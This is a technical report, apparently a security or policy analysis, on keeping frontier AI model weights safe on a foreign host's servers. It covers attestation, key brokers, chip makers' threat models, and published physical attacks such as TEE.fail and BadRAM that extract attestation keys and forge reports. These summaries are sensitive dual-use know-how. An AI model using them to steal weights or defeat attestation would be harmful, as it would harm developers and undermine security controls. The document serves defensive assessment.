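The minimum version in condition 3 is meant to exclude firmware with known flaws, but it works only if the chip reports its version accurately. Condition 7 is a simple form of what Pattern Labs and Anthropic call controlled availability, in which the broker stays offline until a machine needs the key. This gives the host fewer opportunities, but the host can always claim that a server crashed and needs the key again.

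### Who runs the verifier?

Whoever runs the verifier can approve a machine that fails every check. The broker follows its verdict, so the verifier needs as much protection as the weight key. A developer has several options:

| Who runs it | What it can check | Difficulty on a foreign campus |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA, as an online service | GPU reports | The developer needs another verifier for the processor and the CVM |
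| The processor maker, as Intel does for TDX | Processor and CVM reports | The developer relies on another company's service for each start |
| A cloud provider | Usually machines in its own cloud | The provider may be the host |
| A specialist company | Processor, GPU and CVM reports | The company, or its installation on the campus, becomes a target |
| The developer, on its own premises | All reports, using the makers' certificates and reference values | The developer has to build and guard it, and needs a working link to the campus |

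The developer always has to trust the chip makers, since they issue the certificates. If it runs the verifier itself, it doesn't have to trust anyone else's service. NVIDIA's Local GPU Verifier checks GPU reports without NVIDIA's online service. For Kubernetes, NVIDIA's *Appendix F. Deployment Detail Checklist* also points to Trustee, an open-source verifier and key broker that a developer can run itself.

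A verifier on the campus has to fetch revocation lists over the host's network. NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* recommends storing GPU reference data in advance for sites without an internet connection. The host could then withhold updates until the stored copy expires, so the copy should expire quickly. A verifier at the developer's site gets the lists directly, and the host can only delay its own requests for the key.

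The broker's location matters for the same reasons. Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places for the key service. A cloud provider's own key service is the easiest to set up, but anyone who takes over the developer's administrator account can edit the release policy and decrypt the weights. If the provider is also the host, it has both the encrypted file and the machine that can decrypt it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say this breaks the assurance. A service on the developer's own machine avoids that danger, but the developer has to write secure software for checking reports, and a single mistake in it can let a malicious program through.

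The third place is inside the TEE that runs the model, where the key never has to leave protected memory. Pattern Labs and Anthropic read RAND's requirements for SL4 and SL5 as effectively calling for this. It makes sense in a guarded domestic data center because it keeps the key from the developer's own staff. But on a foreign campus, it puts the key on the host's hardware, where anyone who can break the TEE can get it. Confidential AI runs its broker in a separate CVM. A developer could put such a CVM on its own premises, which would protect the key from insiders without giving the host physical access to the machine that holds it.

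### Approved code that cannot output the weights

A matching measurement identifies the program in the CVM but does not show that the program is safe. The program holds the weights in plaintext, and the host supplies its network connection and can send it any input. If a bug let the host read the program's memory at 1 megabyte per second, the 1 TB model would leak in less than twelve days. Only the host monitors the campus network, so the developer might never notice.

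Pattern Labs (now called Irregular) and Anthropic designed the program as a minimal loader. It fetches the encrypted weights, obtains the key, runs the model and returns the answers, communicating with the host only through one predefined channel. The program's image isn't secret and the host could take it apart, so it contains none of the developer's secrets. It works with many models, whose weights and architectures arrive separately in encrypted form.

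The program cannot be completely closed, because it has to accept prompts and send answers. Even the code that reads a prompt or looks up a network address can have exploitable bugs, and the host can pose as the server at the other end. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend starting from an empty image and adding only the libraries the program needs. They also warn that any broker that releases the key to a CVM in debug mode would probably release it even outside a TEE.

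According to the paper, all parties should be able to audit the source code, either because the developer and the host own it jointly or because it is open to everyone. Kerner (2026) reported in September, in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, that Cohere plans to publish the full serving software for its Model Vault service so that auditors can check that it doesn't log or export data. Cohere aims to protect its customers' data, but auditors could also check the software for ways to export weights. A real drawback of publication is that it helps a hostile host look for bugs, though the host could study the unencrypted image anyway.

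The audited source code may not match the program that runs, because an attacker who controls the build environment can insert malicious code during compilation. A reproducible build lets several parties detect this by compiling the same source on their own machines and checking that the results are identical down to the last bit. The compiler, the container image and the final packaging must all be reproducible, because a difference in any of them changes the measurement. Without a reproducible build, the parties can use tools that compare a compiled program with its source, or rely on an outside organization that vouches for both. The developer then signs the image and adds its measurement to the policy.

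The developer also has to remove old measurements from the approved list. An image with a known bug is still correctly signed, so a host that kept a copy can launch it, pass attestation and exploit the bug once the weights are loaded. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe this as bringing one's own vulnerable enclave. Approving only the current image, as condition 4 does, prevents this attack.

Preparing the weights, which the paper calls provisioning, mostly means encrypting them and storing the result. AES-GCM can encrypt at most about 69 GB in one message, so the developer has to split the 1 TB file into at least 15 parts and never reuse an initialization vector. The unencrypted original is a bigger concern, since a thief would prefer it to the encrypted copy on the campus. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest destroying the original after encryption or, for models at SL4 and SL5, finishing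 the training inside a TEE so that no unprotected copy ever exists.

### NVIDIA's design for customers' machines

NVIDIA's reference architecture for serving closed models on customers' own servers, last updated in June 2026, divides the work between a model provider and a platform operator. In the running example, these are the developer and the host. The provider builds the image and sets the conditions for releasing the key. The operator runs the servers, which includes setting up the firmware and the GPUs' confidential mode, launching the CVM and keeping the service running. The operator never receives the key or plaintext weights, and the provider never sees the customer's prompts.

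According to NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary*, every component that can access plaintext weights, prompts or intermediate results must be inside the attested boundary. The image contains the inference server, the attestation program and a few supporting parts, with remote login disabled. NVIDIA differs from Pattern Labs and Anthropic on secrecy. It describes the image as encrypted and says the provider keeps control of its source code. It generally expects the parties to agree on signed files and measurements without reading each other's code. For higher-risk deployments, it suggests source review, an outside audit or evidence of a reproducible build. Hosting frontier weights on a foreign campus is a higher-risk deployment.

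In NVIDIA's example, the company Fortanix provides both the verifier and the broker, either as an online service or as software that the customer runs. NVIDIA tested this setup on Dell servers, each with two AMD processors and eight RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell GPUs. The GPUs in one server have about 760 GiB of memory in total, too little for the 1 TB (931 GiB) of weights in the running example, and NVIDIA's configuration template assigns only one GPU to each CVM. The supported hardware also includes the B200, but NVIDIA's published test does not cover a model that large.

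NVIDIA also specifies tests to run before a site goes live. The broker should release a harmless test key to an approved CVM and refuse it to a CVM with a changed image, altered launch settings, expired revocation data or a GPU outside confidential mode. In another test, the provider disables the key and the model must fail to start. Disabling the key prevents future starts, but a model that is already running has its key and can continue until something stops it. These tests show whether the policy is working, but the operator doesn't try to forge a report in any of them.

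For a foreign campus, a developer should change where the release procedure keeps the keys. NVIDIA has the provider load the keys and the policy into a key service on the customer's premises. This suits a bank that has signed a license and wants the model to keep running when its internet connection fails. With a hostile host, it puts the key in a building the host owns, protected by whatever hardware holds it. The host could then attack that hardware physically or compromise the key-release administrator, and NVIDIA's threat model excludes both.

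### The Weight Custody Manifest

On the campus, the developer's policy could simply be a settings file in its own broker. OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, wants a common format that any developer, customer and broker could use. In September 2026 it released the Weight Custody Manifest, an open specification with software and a public test suite (Pogorelec, 2026, *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*). Imran Siddique, OPAQUE's chief platform officer, said the standard "protects the model from the customer", while existing products mostly do the reverse.

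The manifest is a file that identifies a particular set of weights and lists the conditions for unlocking them, including the approved measurements and the required hardware reports. The model's builder and a custodian, which runs the key broker, both sign it. The broker stores the identity of the manifest it accepts, so an attacker can't create a more permissive manifest, sign it with other keys and submit it with a request. The rest of the exchange resembles the one in the Pattern Labs and Anthropic paper, with a single-use challenge, processor and GPU reports, and a key sealed to the machine that sent the reports. The specification also requires the CVM to renew its permission at intervals, and to stop serving and erase the key if renewal fails.

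The choice of custodian would matter a great deal in Abu Dhabi, because a state that insists on control over its infrastructure might ask for a local custodian, and the custodian's broker can release the key. Requiring the developer to sign the manifest too would not stop a dishonest custodian from ignoring it. The developer should therefore be its own custodian or choose one outside the host's control.

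The public example in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, an article by Siddique, demonstrates only the policy check. The broker released a placeholder key for a request with the approved measurement, then refused a request whose measurement was not on the manifest's list. Both requests used made-up attestation reports, and the exchange ran as ordinary software, without a TEE or any weights.

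The test suite has similar limits. Its 91 cases are split into four levels of 32, 37, 12 and 10, and the reference software passes all of them. They cover manifest signatures, decisions to release or refuse the key, key handling after release, and models derived from other models. A developer can use them to check whether another implementation follows the same rules. But the processor reports in the tests chain to artificial root certificates, and the tests don't check the cryptography of GPU reports. OPAQUE also ran the suite on its own software, so that result is not an independent certification.

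OPAQUE tested the exchange on real hardware, using an NVIDIA H100 and separate AMD and Intel servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. This is better evidence that the protocol works with genuine reports. But neither cloud was trying to steal the key, so the test shows little about whether the key would be safe from a host that physically opens its servers. Siddique also says that approval does not make a program safe: "An attested application with an approved export function still has that function."

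### When the signature is valid and the key is stolen

All of these designs depend on the attestation key staying inside the chip. A valid signature proves that someone with the private key signed exactly this report, but the signer could be anyone with a copy of the key rather than the chip. Pogorelec makes this point about the Weight Custody Manifest, but it applies equally to NVIDIA's architecture and to the Pattern Labs and Anthropic design.

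Suppose the owner of the campus extracts the attestation key from one of its listed processors, as researchers with physical access have done with some chips. The owner can now write the processor's report itself, with the new nonce, the measurement of the approved image, the latest firmware version and a public key whose private half it holds. The certificate is genuine and leads to AMD's root, and it appears on no revocation list because AMD doesn't know about the theft. The owner still needs GPU reports, but it can get them from eight genuine B200s in confidential mode, because the software that was supposed to confirm that they belong to the same server is no longer there. This meets all the policy's conditions, so the broker seals the weight key to the owner's public key.

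Revoking a stolen attestation key can help only after the manufacturer learns of the theft, and the manufacturer has little reason to suspect an owner who uses the key once and keeps quiet. Encrypting each site's copy of the weights with a different key doesn't help either, since the stolen weight key decrypts the copy already on the owner's disks.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic list a stolen attestation key among the risks of the underlying hardware. They say the service provider must guarantee that the key stays secret and the measurements are accurate. It is reasonable to ask this of an ordinary cloud provider, a large company with a reputation to protect. On the foreign campus, the service provider is the host, so the guarantee would have to come from the party the developer is trying to keep out. If the host broke that guarantee, the broker's log would show an approved image restarting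 on a listed server.

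## What do chip makers promise against someone who holds the machine?

AMD, Intel and NVIDIA promise to protect a CVM from someone who controls all the other software on a server. They promise much less against someone who can open the server, and all three have described that promise more narrowly since researchers published cheap physical attacks in 2025.

Each chip maker sets out its promise in a threat model, which describes the attackers and attacks that a product should resist. If an attack is "out of scope", the company doesn't promise to stop it, or to fix the product after someone carries it out.

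### NVIDIA

In the 2023 paper on the H100, Nertney gives confidential mode three goals. Two are to stop the host from reading or altering the CVM's contents. The third is to protect against "basic physical attacks", so that interposers on PCIe or on DDR memory, a server's standard main memory, "cannot leak data or code". The paper excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" but does not define the term.

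NVIDIA cannot keep the DDR part of that promise by itself. The GPU encrypts what it sends over PCIe, but the CPU encrypts the server's main memory (DDR), and Nertney leaves that protection to the CPU makers. AMD and Intel both now exclude interposer attacks on memory while the server is running from what they promise to protect against.

The August 2025 update by Nertney and Mandakolathur repeats the goals and exclusions for both Hopper and Blackwell, but it names only PCIe as a connection that an attacker might tap and that the GPU's encryption would protect. In 2023, Nertney had also named NVLink.

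NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, part of the June 2026 reference design for closed models on customers' servers, fits the foreign campus best. It lists "side channels, or physical attack" among the things that confidential computing does not protect against, with no exception for basic attacks. (A side channel is an indirect leak, for example through timing or power use.) NVIDIA promises that data center staff shouldn't see the weights "through normal platform control", which covers a technician who logs in to the server but not one who physically tampers with it.

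NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* offers ["strong data and model security"](NVIDIA) for Rubin, but it is a product page, not a threat model. Until NVIDIA publishes a threat model for Rubin, a developer should assume the June 2026 exclusion applies.

### AMD

The processor maker matters as much as NVIDIA here, and the example policy for the 1 TB model assumes AMD processors. AMD (2020) describes the threat model for SEV-SNP in a white paper that its developer page still lists. SEV-SNP can block a cold boot attack, in which someone chills the memory chips so they keep their contents and reads them elsewhere. AMD excludes from the threat model attacks on the wires between processor and memory while the CVM is running, because they are "very complex and require a significant level of local access and resources".

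The exclusion follows from how SEV-SNP stops tampering. The processor keeps a table of who owns each 4-kilobyte page of memory and checks it before any software writes to a page, so the hypervisor cannot overwrite the CVM's data. An interposer changes the signals after they leave the processor, so the table cannot stop it.

The 2020 paper was less clear about an attacker who only records memory traffic. Its threat table lists two physical attacks, cold boot and manipulating the memory wires of a running machine, and neither covers recording ciphertext from those wires. AMD clarified its position in October 2025, after researchers had read DDR5 memory this way. *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no fix because "physical vector attacks are out of scope". That exclusion is broader than the table it cites, which includes cold boot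 among the threats that SEV-SNP addresses. A month earlier, in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025), AMD had also declined to fix an attack that needed access to the motherboard.

AMD had made broader claims about the product to software developers. In slides from 2021, AMD's Brijesh Singh recommended SEV-SNP for the public cloud and "any scenario where the hosting environment cannot be trusted", but he claimed physical protection only against "offline" attacks such as cold boot.

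### Intel

In October 2020, Intel announced memory encryption for its next server processors and promoted it as protection against physical attacks. The announcement mentioned thieves who chill and remove memory modules, and "purpose-built attack hardware". An Intel white paper added that the encryption "helps protect against memory bus probing".

Five years later, researchers used an interposer to extract an attestation key from an Intel processor. Intel replied that its memory encryption gives "limited confidentiality protection" against physical attackers and no protection against tampering or replay, according to The Hacker News (2025). Intel did not plan to give the problem a CVE, the public identifier for a security flaw. On 28 October 2025, after the researchers extended the attack to newer processors with DDR5 memory, Intel wrote in *TEE.fail* (2025) that the new work "does not change"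 its position that such attacks are out of scope.

Intel (2026) explains the limits of its memory encryption in a technical paper first released in November 2025. Its processors use AES-XTS, which has no counter that changes from one write to the next, so with a given key, the same 16 bytes at the same address always produce the same ciphertext. An attacker learns very little from seeing the ciphertext once, as in a cold boot attack, but over weeks of watching can see values recur and build a dictionary that matches ciphertext to plaintext.

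Such a dictionary would probably not reveal the weights directly. At one byte per weight, a 16-byte block has up to 2¹²⁸ possible values, and the program would rarely need to rewrite it. The danger is greater for software that repeatedly writes a few guessable values to the same place, as some cryptographic code does. Intel suggests mixing random data into such values on every write, which takes extra memory.

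TDX has two modes, and the more protective one stores a 28-bit tag with each 64-byte line of memory. The processor computes the tag from the ciphertext, the address and a secret key, so a random change would pass the check only about once in 268 million tries. But the tag doesn't record when the processor wrote the line. An interposer can copy a line and its tag and put both back later, and the check will pass. Intel states that neither mode protects against physical replay.

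### The promises side by side

Some of these promises are narrower than the industry's own definition of confidential computing. The Confidential Computing Consortium counted monitoring the lines between components among the basic attacks the technology should address. The consortium's *3 Degrees of Confidential Computing* (May 2026), whose lead editor works at NVIDIA, says the technology is not a "monolithic security control" and grades its use by how deeply servers, networks and applications adopt it.

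| Statement | Physical attacks covered | Physical attacks excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Nertney, H100, July 2023 | Interposers on PCIe and DDR | "Sophisticated" attacks |
| Nertney and Mandakolathur, Hopper and Blackwell, August 2025 | The same | The same |
| NVIDIA, closed models on customers' servers, June 2026 | None | "Physical attack" |
| AMD, SEV-SNP, January 2020 | Cold boot | Attacks on the memory wires of a running machine |
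| AMD, SEV-SNP, October 2025 | None named | "Physical vector attacks" |
| Intel, SGX and TDX, October 2025 | None named | Reading memory traffic with an interposer |
| Intel, SGX and TDX, April 2026 | Reading ciphertext once; some tampering in the stronger mode | Repeated reading; replay; all tampering in the weaker mode |
| Confidential Computing Consortium, general definition, November 2022 | Chilled memory, monitoring lines between components | Long-term or invasive access |

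A server's owner can do everything an administrator or technician can, and more. Every chip maker promises protection against an administrator who never touches the server, apart from some side channels. AMD and Intel also promise protection against a technician who removes a memory module, and NVIDIA's 2025 wording covers one who taps the PCIe link. Neither AMD nor Intel promises protection against a technician who leaves an interposer on the memory of a running server.

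### Why the companies stop there

Confidential computing for virtual machines began as a product for customers of cloud companies. The first two versions of AMD's technology, from 2016 and 2017, assumed that the cloud company's hypervisor was "benign but vulnerable". The later SEV-SNP assumed a malicious hypervisor, but not a malicious owner of the building.

Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026) explain in *AMD SEV-SNP* that the cloud company usually runs the hypervisor and houses the hardware, but the threat model trusts it only in the second role. This makes sense for a large cloud company. One hacker with stolen credentials can attack thousands of servers through software, from another country and against the company's wishes. A physical attack requires someone inside a guarded hall, and a company that allowed it would risk losing its customers. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that the highest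 level of trust takes more than physical measures such as restricted entry and vetted technicians. This implies that the data center has those measures too, but on the foreign campus the host does the vetting.

Speed is the other main reason. AES-XTS needs no extra data in memory, so it hardly slows the processor. To defeat the dictionary, the processor would have to keep a counter for every line and increase it at each write, so that the same value never encrypts the same way twice. To prevent replay, it would also have to protect the counters, usually with a Merkle tree, a hierarchy of hashes whose top value never leaves the chip. *Secure Scattered Memory* (Geng, Che and colleagues, 2024) finds that among the existing schemes it compares, only counters combined with authentication codes and a Merkle tree give full protection, and that they add substantial overhead.

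The large size of modern memory adds to the overhead. A terabyte contains about 16 billion lines of 64 bytes. If each node of the tree covers eight entries, the tree has twelve levels, and in the worst case the processor has to read from every level to verify one line. Caching the upper levels avoids most of these reads. Intel's first version of SGX used counters and a tree, but only for a small reserved region of memory, whereas TDX has to cover whole virtual machines. Even the 28-bit tag takes up space that would otherwise help correct memory errors.

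The argument from speed is weaker for the 1 TB model than for most cloud software, because the GPUs do nearly all the arithmetic and the weights pass through the processor's memory only while the model loads. A developer would probably accept slower main memory in return for protection against attacks that use replay or dictionaries. But AMD and Intel design one memory controller for all cloud software, and a few AI developers are a small part of that market.

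### The host can always switch the service off

None of the companies promises to protect the CVM against denial of service, either. NVIDIA trusts the platform operator for availability, and accepts that the operator can cut the power, block the network or refuse to launch the virtual machine. Bertani et al. compared Intel's, AMD's, Arm's and IBM's designs in *Confidential Computing* and found that all four treat denial of service as out of scope.

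Chip makers can't promise that a machine will keep running, because whoever holds it can cut the power. AMD also wants the hypervisor to be able to stop a virtual machine, because otherwise a malicious customer could take over a server and refuse to give it back. To keep services available, Asad and colleagues recommend redundancy, several cloud providers and service contracts.

Switching the machine off does not by itself reveal the weights, because the memory keys are lost. But a shutdown gives the host leverage, especially if government agencies or hospitals in its country rely on the model, and the developer may be unable to tell sabotage from an accidental failure such as a broken cooling pump. The host can also prepare an attack by fitting an interposer while the server is off, then request the weight key again after restarting it.

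### Does "out of scope" mean "insecure"?

An exclusion does not show that an attack works. Companies exclude attacks of very different difficulty. Asad and colleagues list tapping the memory wires alongside cutting open a chip's package, which takes far more skill and can destroy the chip. NVIDIA's exclusion covers reading the HBM inside a sealed H100, which may be extremely hard. Companies also sometimes defend against attacks they exclude. In December 2025, AMD released firmware to fix a flaw that could let an attacker run code on its security processor. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes the attack as needing physical access and falling outside the threat model, and the fix as an extra layer of defense. AMD's firmware now also checks at startup for a trick that makes two memory addresses point to the same place, and includes the result in the attestation report.

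An attack may still work even when a chip maker aims to protect against it. NVIDIA's 2023 goal included protection against interposers on DDR memory, and researchers have since used interposers to read secrets from DDR memory.

Defenders of the exclusions argue that physical attacks need possession of the machine, special tools and time. These are serious obstacles in an ordinary cloud, where a technician at an open server has little time and may be noticed. Asad and colleagues say that the recent attacks "confirm rather than refute" the decision to leave physical attacks out of the threat model. By the same reasoning, Intel advises keeping the servers in a secure place and choosing a cloud company with independent physical security.

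A foreign host has the access, resources and time for a physical attack. It possesses the servers from the day they arrive. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys* puts the parts for the DDR5 interposer at under $1,000, which makes AMD's 2020 remark about "resources" look dated. The host also schedules its own maintenance, so it can take a server offline for a week and report it as a repair. Intel's advice gives the developer little help, because the developer needs protection from the same host that guards the building.

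In *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, an October 2025 article in Ars Technica, the security researcher HD Moore was surprised that Intel and AMD could call physical access "out of scope when it's the entire point". The article notes that all three chip makers promote TEEs for servers at remote sites, where physical access is a leading threat. The criticism is fair as a response to the marketing, but it understates what the technology protects against. Someone who steals a switched-off server from a remote site gets only ciphertext, and an administrator still can't read the CVM's memory.

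Reputation still restrains a foreign host to some extent, because a host that depends on American chips and models could lose its supply if caught. That threat may deter theft more than any hardware protection, but only if the developer is likely to find out. An interposer that only reads traffic doesn't change the attestation report, and a state that wants the weights badly enough may accept the risk.

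A vendor's threat model therefore doesn't show that the weights are safe on the campus. The developer has to assess each attack the threat model excludes separately, starting with whether anyone has carried it out. The developer also needs protection that the chips don't provide. ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency, concludes that confidential computing is ["not sufficient on its own"](ANSSI) to secure an entire system, and RAND also calls for physical protection.

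## How have researchers defeated these protections with physical access?

Researchers have publicly carried out several of the physical attacks that chip makers exclude from their security guarantees. Five of these attacks, published between 2021 and 2025, needed equipment costing about $10 to $1,000. None of the five involved opening a GPU. In three of them, researchers extracted secret keys that processors use to prove they are genuine. An attacker who can forge a processor's attestation report can get the weight key from the developer's broker and decrypt the stored weights on any computer.

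### Why the same value gives the same ciphertext

Most of these attacks work because server memory encryption is deterministic, meaning the same value at the same address always produces the same ciphertext until the key changes. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) calls this a major root cause of the two best-known recent attacks, Battering RAM and TEE.fail.

A processor encrypts memory in blocks of 16 bytes. The usual methods, AES-XTS and AES-XEX, mix in a number T that depends on the block's address, so that equal blocks in different places look different:

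C = E(P ⊕ T) ⊕ T

The processor encrypts memory using AES with a key that never leaves the chip. At any one address, the encryption stays the same, so the ciphertext changes only when the plaintext does. Someone watching the wires between processor and memory can't calculate the plaintext from the ciphertext, but can tell when an earlier value has returned to that address.

Suppose a program works through a secret number of five digits, each from 0 to 3, and writes each digit in turn to the same address. The observer records five ciphertexts, shortened here to two characters each: E1, B4, 09, 09, 7C. The third and fourth digits must be equal, and the others must all differ. There are 4⁵ = 1,024 possible numbers, but only 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways to match four ciphertexts to four digits, so the observer has 24 numbers left to try. If the observer has also watched the program write 0, 1, 2 and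 3 to that address in a known order, no guessing is needed:

| Value written | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ciphertext at this address | 7C | E1 | 09 | B4 |

The secret number is 13220. The observer never had the key, and a stronger cipher used in the same way would not have helped.

To sign a message with an elliptic-curve key, cryptographic software multiplies a known point on the curve by a secret number. It typically fills a table with small multiples of the point, splits the secret number into short digits, and copies one table entry into place for each digit. With four-bit digits, the table has only sixteen entries. Programmers write this code to run in constant time, so that neither its duration nor the addresses it uses depend on the secret, but the copied values still do. *TEE.fail*, a security conference poster by Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), describes building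 a dictionary of the table's ciphertexts and matching each copied entry's ciphertext against it to recover the digits.

One signature is enough. In ECDSA, a widely used signature scheme, the secret number k is new for every signature. The signature on a message with hash h consists of two numbers, r and s, with

s = k⁻¹(h + r·d) mod n

where d is the signer's permanent private key and n is a public constant. Solving for d gives

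d = r⁻¹(s·k − h) mod n

Anyone who has the message and its signature knows everything on the right except k, so an observer who learns k can calculate the permanent key. Chuang and colleagues extracted an Intel attestation key by watching a single signing operation.

Intel's earlier SGX for personal computers avoided this by changing T at every write. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel dropped this feature from the server version so that protected memory could grow from 512 MB to 1 TB.

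### A voltage drop during startup

The oldest of the five attacks targets a different part of the chip, the AMD Secure Processor. This small separate computer inside AMD's processors manages the memory keys of CVMs and signs their attestation reports. When the server starts, a program fixed permanently in this computer checks a public key and then uses it to verify AMD's firmware. In *One Glitch to Rule Them All*, Buhren and Krachenfels (2021) briefly lowered the chip's supply voltage during startup. The resulting error made the program accept their own public key, so they could load their own firmware.

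With that firmware, an attacker can decrypt a virtual machine's memory. Buhren and Krachenfels also extracted the chips' endorsement keys, which sign attestation reports, and as proof published their paper's title with valid signatures from those keys. The equipment cost about $42. They had to test each type of processor to find the right length and depth for the voltage drop, after which the attack ran automatically. It worked on Zen 1, Zen 2 and Zen 3, all the AMD generations that supported encrypted virtual machines at the time.

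The attacker needs physical access only to the chip that supplies the key, and after extracting it can forge reports from anywhere. On SEV-SNP, Buhren and Krachenfels recovered the secret from which a chip derives its signing key for each firmware version, so they could sign a report for any version. Forged reports could therefore meet the minimum firmware version in the developer's example policy. AMD can't fix these chips with an update, because the flawed program is permanent. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) described extracting the same kind of secret from Zen 3 server chips through software alone.

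The 2021 paper predates Zen 4 and Zen 5, the processors a developer would probably pair with B200s, so it does not show whether the same method works on them.

### Two addresses for one piece of memory

SEV-SNP's table of who owns each page of memory protects a CVM only if every address leads to its own place in memory. In BadRAM, researchers at KU Leuven and the universities of Lübeck and Birmingham broke that assumption with a memory module that reports more memory than it has. The processor reads the module's size from a small chip on the module at startup. If the chip overstates the size, the processor uses addresses that have no memory of their own, and the module sends them to places already in use. One place then has two addresses, and the host can use the second to alter data that the CVM reaches through the first.

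*BadRAM* (De Meulemeester and Wilk, 2025) describes an attack that defeated the attestation of AMD's SEV-SNP for about $10. The attack needs access to the memory module only once, so someone could tamper with a module before it is installed in a server. Intel's SGX and TDX already checked for the duplicate addresses this attack relies on. AMD has since added the check, so a developer can refuse a server that fails it.

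Battering RAM (2025), by researchers at KU Leuven and Birmingham, got around the startup checks with an interposer that can redirect addresses after the checks have finished. The interposer cost less than €50 and worked on both Intel and AMD servers. KU Leuven said it gives access to memory that should stay protected, and that maintenance staff or a government could use it without leaving a trace. On a foreign campus, the maintenance staff could also be working for the government. KU Leuven also said that software can't easily fix the weakness because it lies in the hardware.

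The attack worked on the older memory standard, DDR4. Servers for eight B200s generally use DDR5, which is faster and harder to tap, so developers could briefly have hoped that newer machines were safe.

### Reading attestation keys from the memory wires

WireTap and TEE.fail, the other two attacks, only observe the memory traffic. Groups including researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University published WireTap in September 2025 and TEE.fail four weeks later. In a statement quoted by The Hacker News, the WireTap researchers said of their own work and Battering RAM that "both SGX and SEV are easy to break using memory interposition".

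Researchers used the WireTap attack to extract an SGX attestation key from a server with DDR4 memory. The attack took less than 45 minutes and required less than $1,000 of equipment, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a review by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual. The server was fully up to date by Intel's standards. The researchers then tested the key against blockchain networks that use SGX to decide which computers to trust. SecurityWeek reported that on Crust, a network that pays people for storing files, they could fake the proof that a file was stored.

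TEE.fail did the same for DDR5 and extended the attack to TDX, which protects whole virtual machines. On Intel processors, SGX and TDX reports both depend on a small Intel program, the Provisioning Certification Enclave. It holds a key that Intel has certified as belonging to a genuine chip, and uses it to certify the keys that sign attestation reports. Chuang and colleagues extracted this key from a server that Intel's system rated "UpToDate", the highest level of trust. With it they could certify their own signing keys and sign any SGX or TDX report on any computer, with no TEE involved. They forged a TDX report with meaningless measurements, and it still passed at the highest level. According to the Ritual engineer's review, the attack takes about 15 minutes. Intel lists its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and the Xeon 6 as affected.

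Earlier research had put the cost of such a setup at around $170,000. Chuang and colleagues built theirs for under $1,000 with second-hand equipment, and say a hobbyist could do it. Their result largely refutes the argument, made by defenders of confidential computing, that physical attacks need a carefully controlled laboratory and expensive equipment. The attacker needs control of the server's operating system, because the researchers could record only one memory channel and had to steer the relevant data onto it. This would stop a technician working alone, but not a host, who already controls the operating system.

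Chuang and colleagues used an interposer to extract signing keys from OpenSSL, a standard cryptography library, while it ran inside a CVM on an AMD Zen 5 server. Zen 5 processors have a feature called ciphertext hiding, which prevents the hypervisor from reading a CVM's encrypted memory. It has no effect on an interposer, which reads the ciphertext from the wires. However, Chuang and colleagues did not extract AMD's attestation key. Sakurai explains that an attacker can take the attestation key on SGX and TDX because it sits in main memory, whereas AMD's Secure Processor has its own memory inside the chip.

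| Attack | Protection attacked | Access needed | Equipment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage glitching, 2021 | AMD SEV and SEV-SNP, Zen 1 to 3 | Motherboard | About $42 | Endorsement keys, forged reports, decrypted memory |
| BadRAM, 2024 | AMD SEV-SNP | Memory module, once | About $10 | Broken attestation; AMD has since added a check |
| Battering RAM, 2025 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR4 | Interposer on the memory | Under €50 | Access to protected memory |
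| WireTap, 2025 | Intel SGX, with DDR4 | Interposer on the memory | Under $1,000 | Attestation key, forged reports |
| TEE.fail, 2025 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | Interposer and control of the operating system | Under $1,000 | On Intel, forged reports; on AMD, keys from inside a CVM |

Intel and AMD treat these attacks as out of scope. Intel has told the researchers that it can't change the memory encryption through an update, so the weakness will last as long as the affected processors stay in service.

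### Borrowing a GPU's report

Chuang and colleagues also bypassed attestation for NVIDIA's confidential computing, without touching the GPU's hardware or breaking its cryptography. The GPU's report did not tie the GPU to a particular virtual machine. Only the measured software inside the confidential virtual machine made that connection, and an attacker who forges the processor's report can claim that software is running when it isn't.

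The researchers forged a TDX report and combined it with a genuine NVIDIA report from a different computer, so the two reports appeared to come from one machine. They used this attack on two applications built on dstack, Phala Network's toolkit for running packaged programs in TDX. One application hosted programming notebooks and the other was a front end for a language model. Both passed NVIDIA attestation while running without any TEE protection.

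In *Proof of Cloud*, Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025) call this type of trick a proxy attack, in which someone combines valid reports from several machines to fake a trusted one. They trace it to a general gap in attestation, which certifies what code is running but not where.

NVIDIA does not appear to have closed the gap. In a June 2026 talk on how the company's attestation is evolving, its engineers Nertney and Gilson (2026) listed tying separate components together, to prevent relay and substitution attacks, among the challenges the industry still has to solve. The problem grows with Vera Rubin, where a verifier has to treat dozens of GPUs, processors and switches as a single system.

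Intel's attestation service can check a processor's report, send the GPU's report to NVIDIA's service and return both results in one signed token. As Intel describes it, the token combines two separate results, which is convenient for the developer but doesn't show that the two chips are connected.

The second is a common format for such results, drafted by engineers from Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA for Microsoft's cloud. Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues (2026), in *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)*, want a developer to release secrets only when the verifier establishes that all components belong together. Their format has an optional field for this, which can be "true", "false" or "unknown". The draft defines how to report the connection but doesn't provide the hardware to prove it. It also assumes that GPUs don't share confidential data over NVLink,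 which rules out the eight-GPU server in the running example.

The design in *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* places the NVIDIA GPU's attestation report in a free field of the TDX report, so that the processor's signature covers both. This prevents someone from swapping in another GPU's report afterward, but an attacker who holds the processor's signing key can put any GPU report in the field and sign the result.

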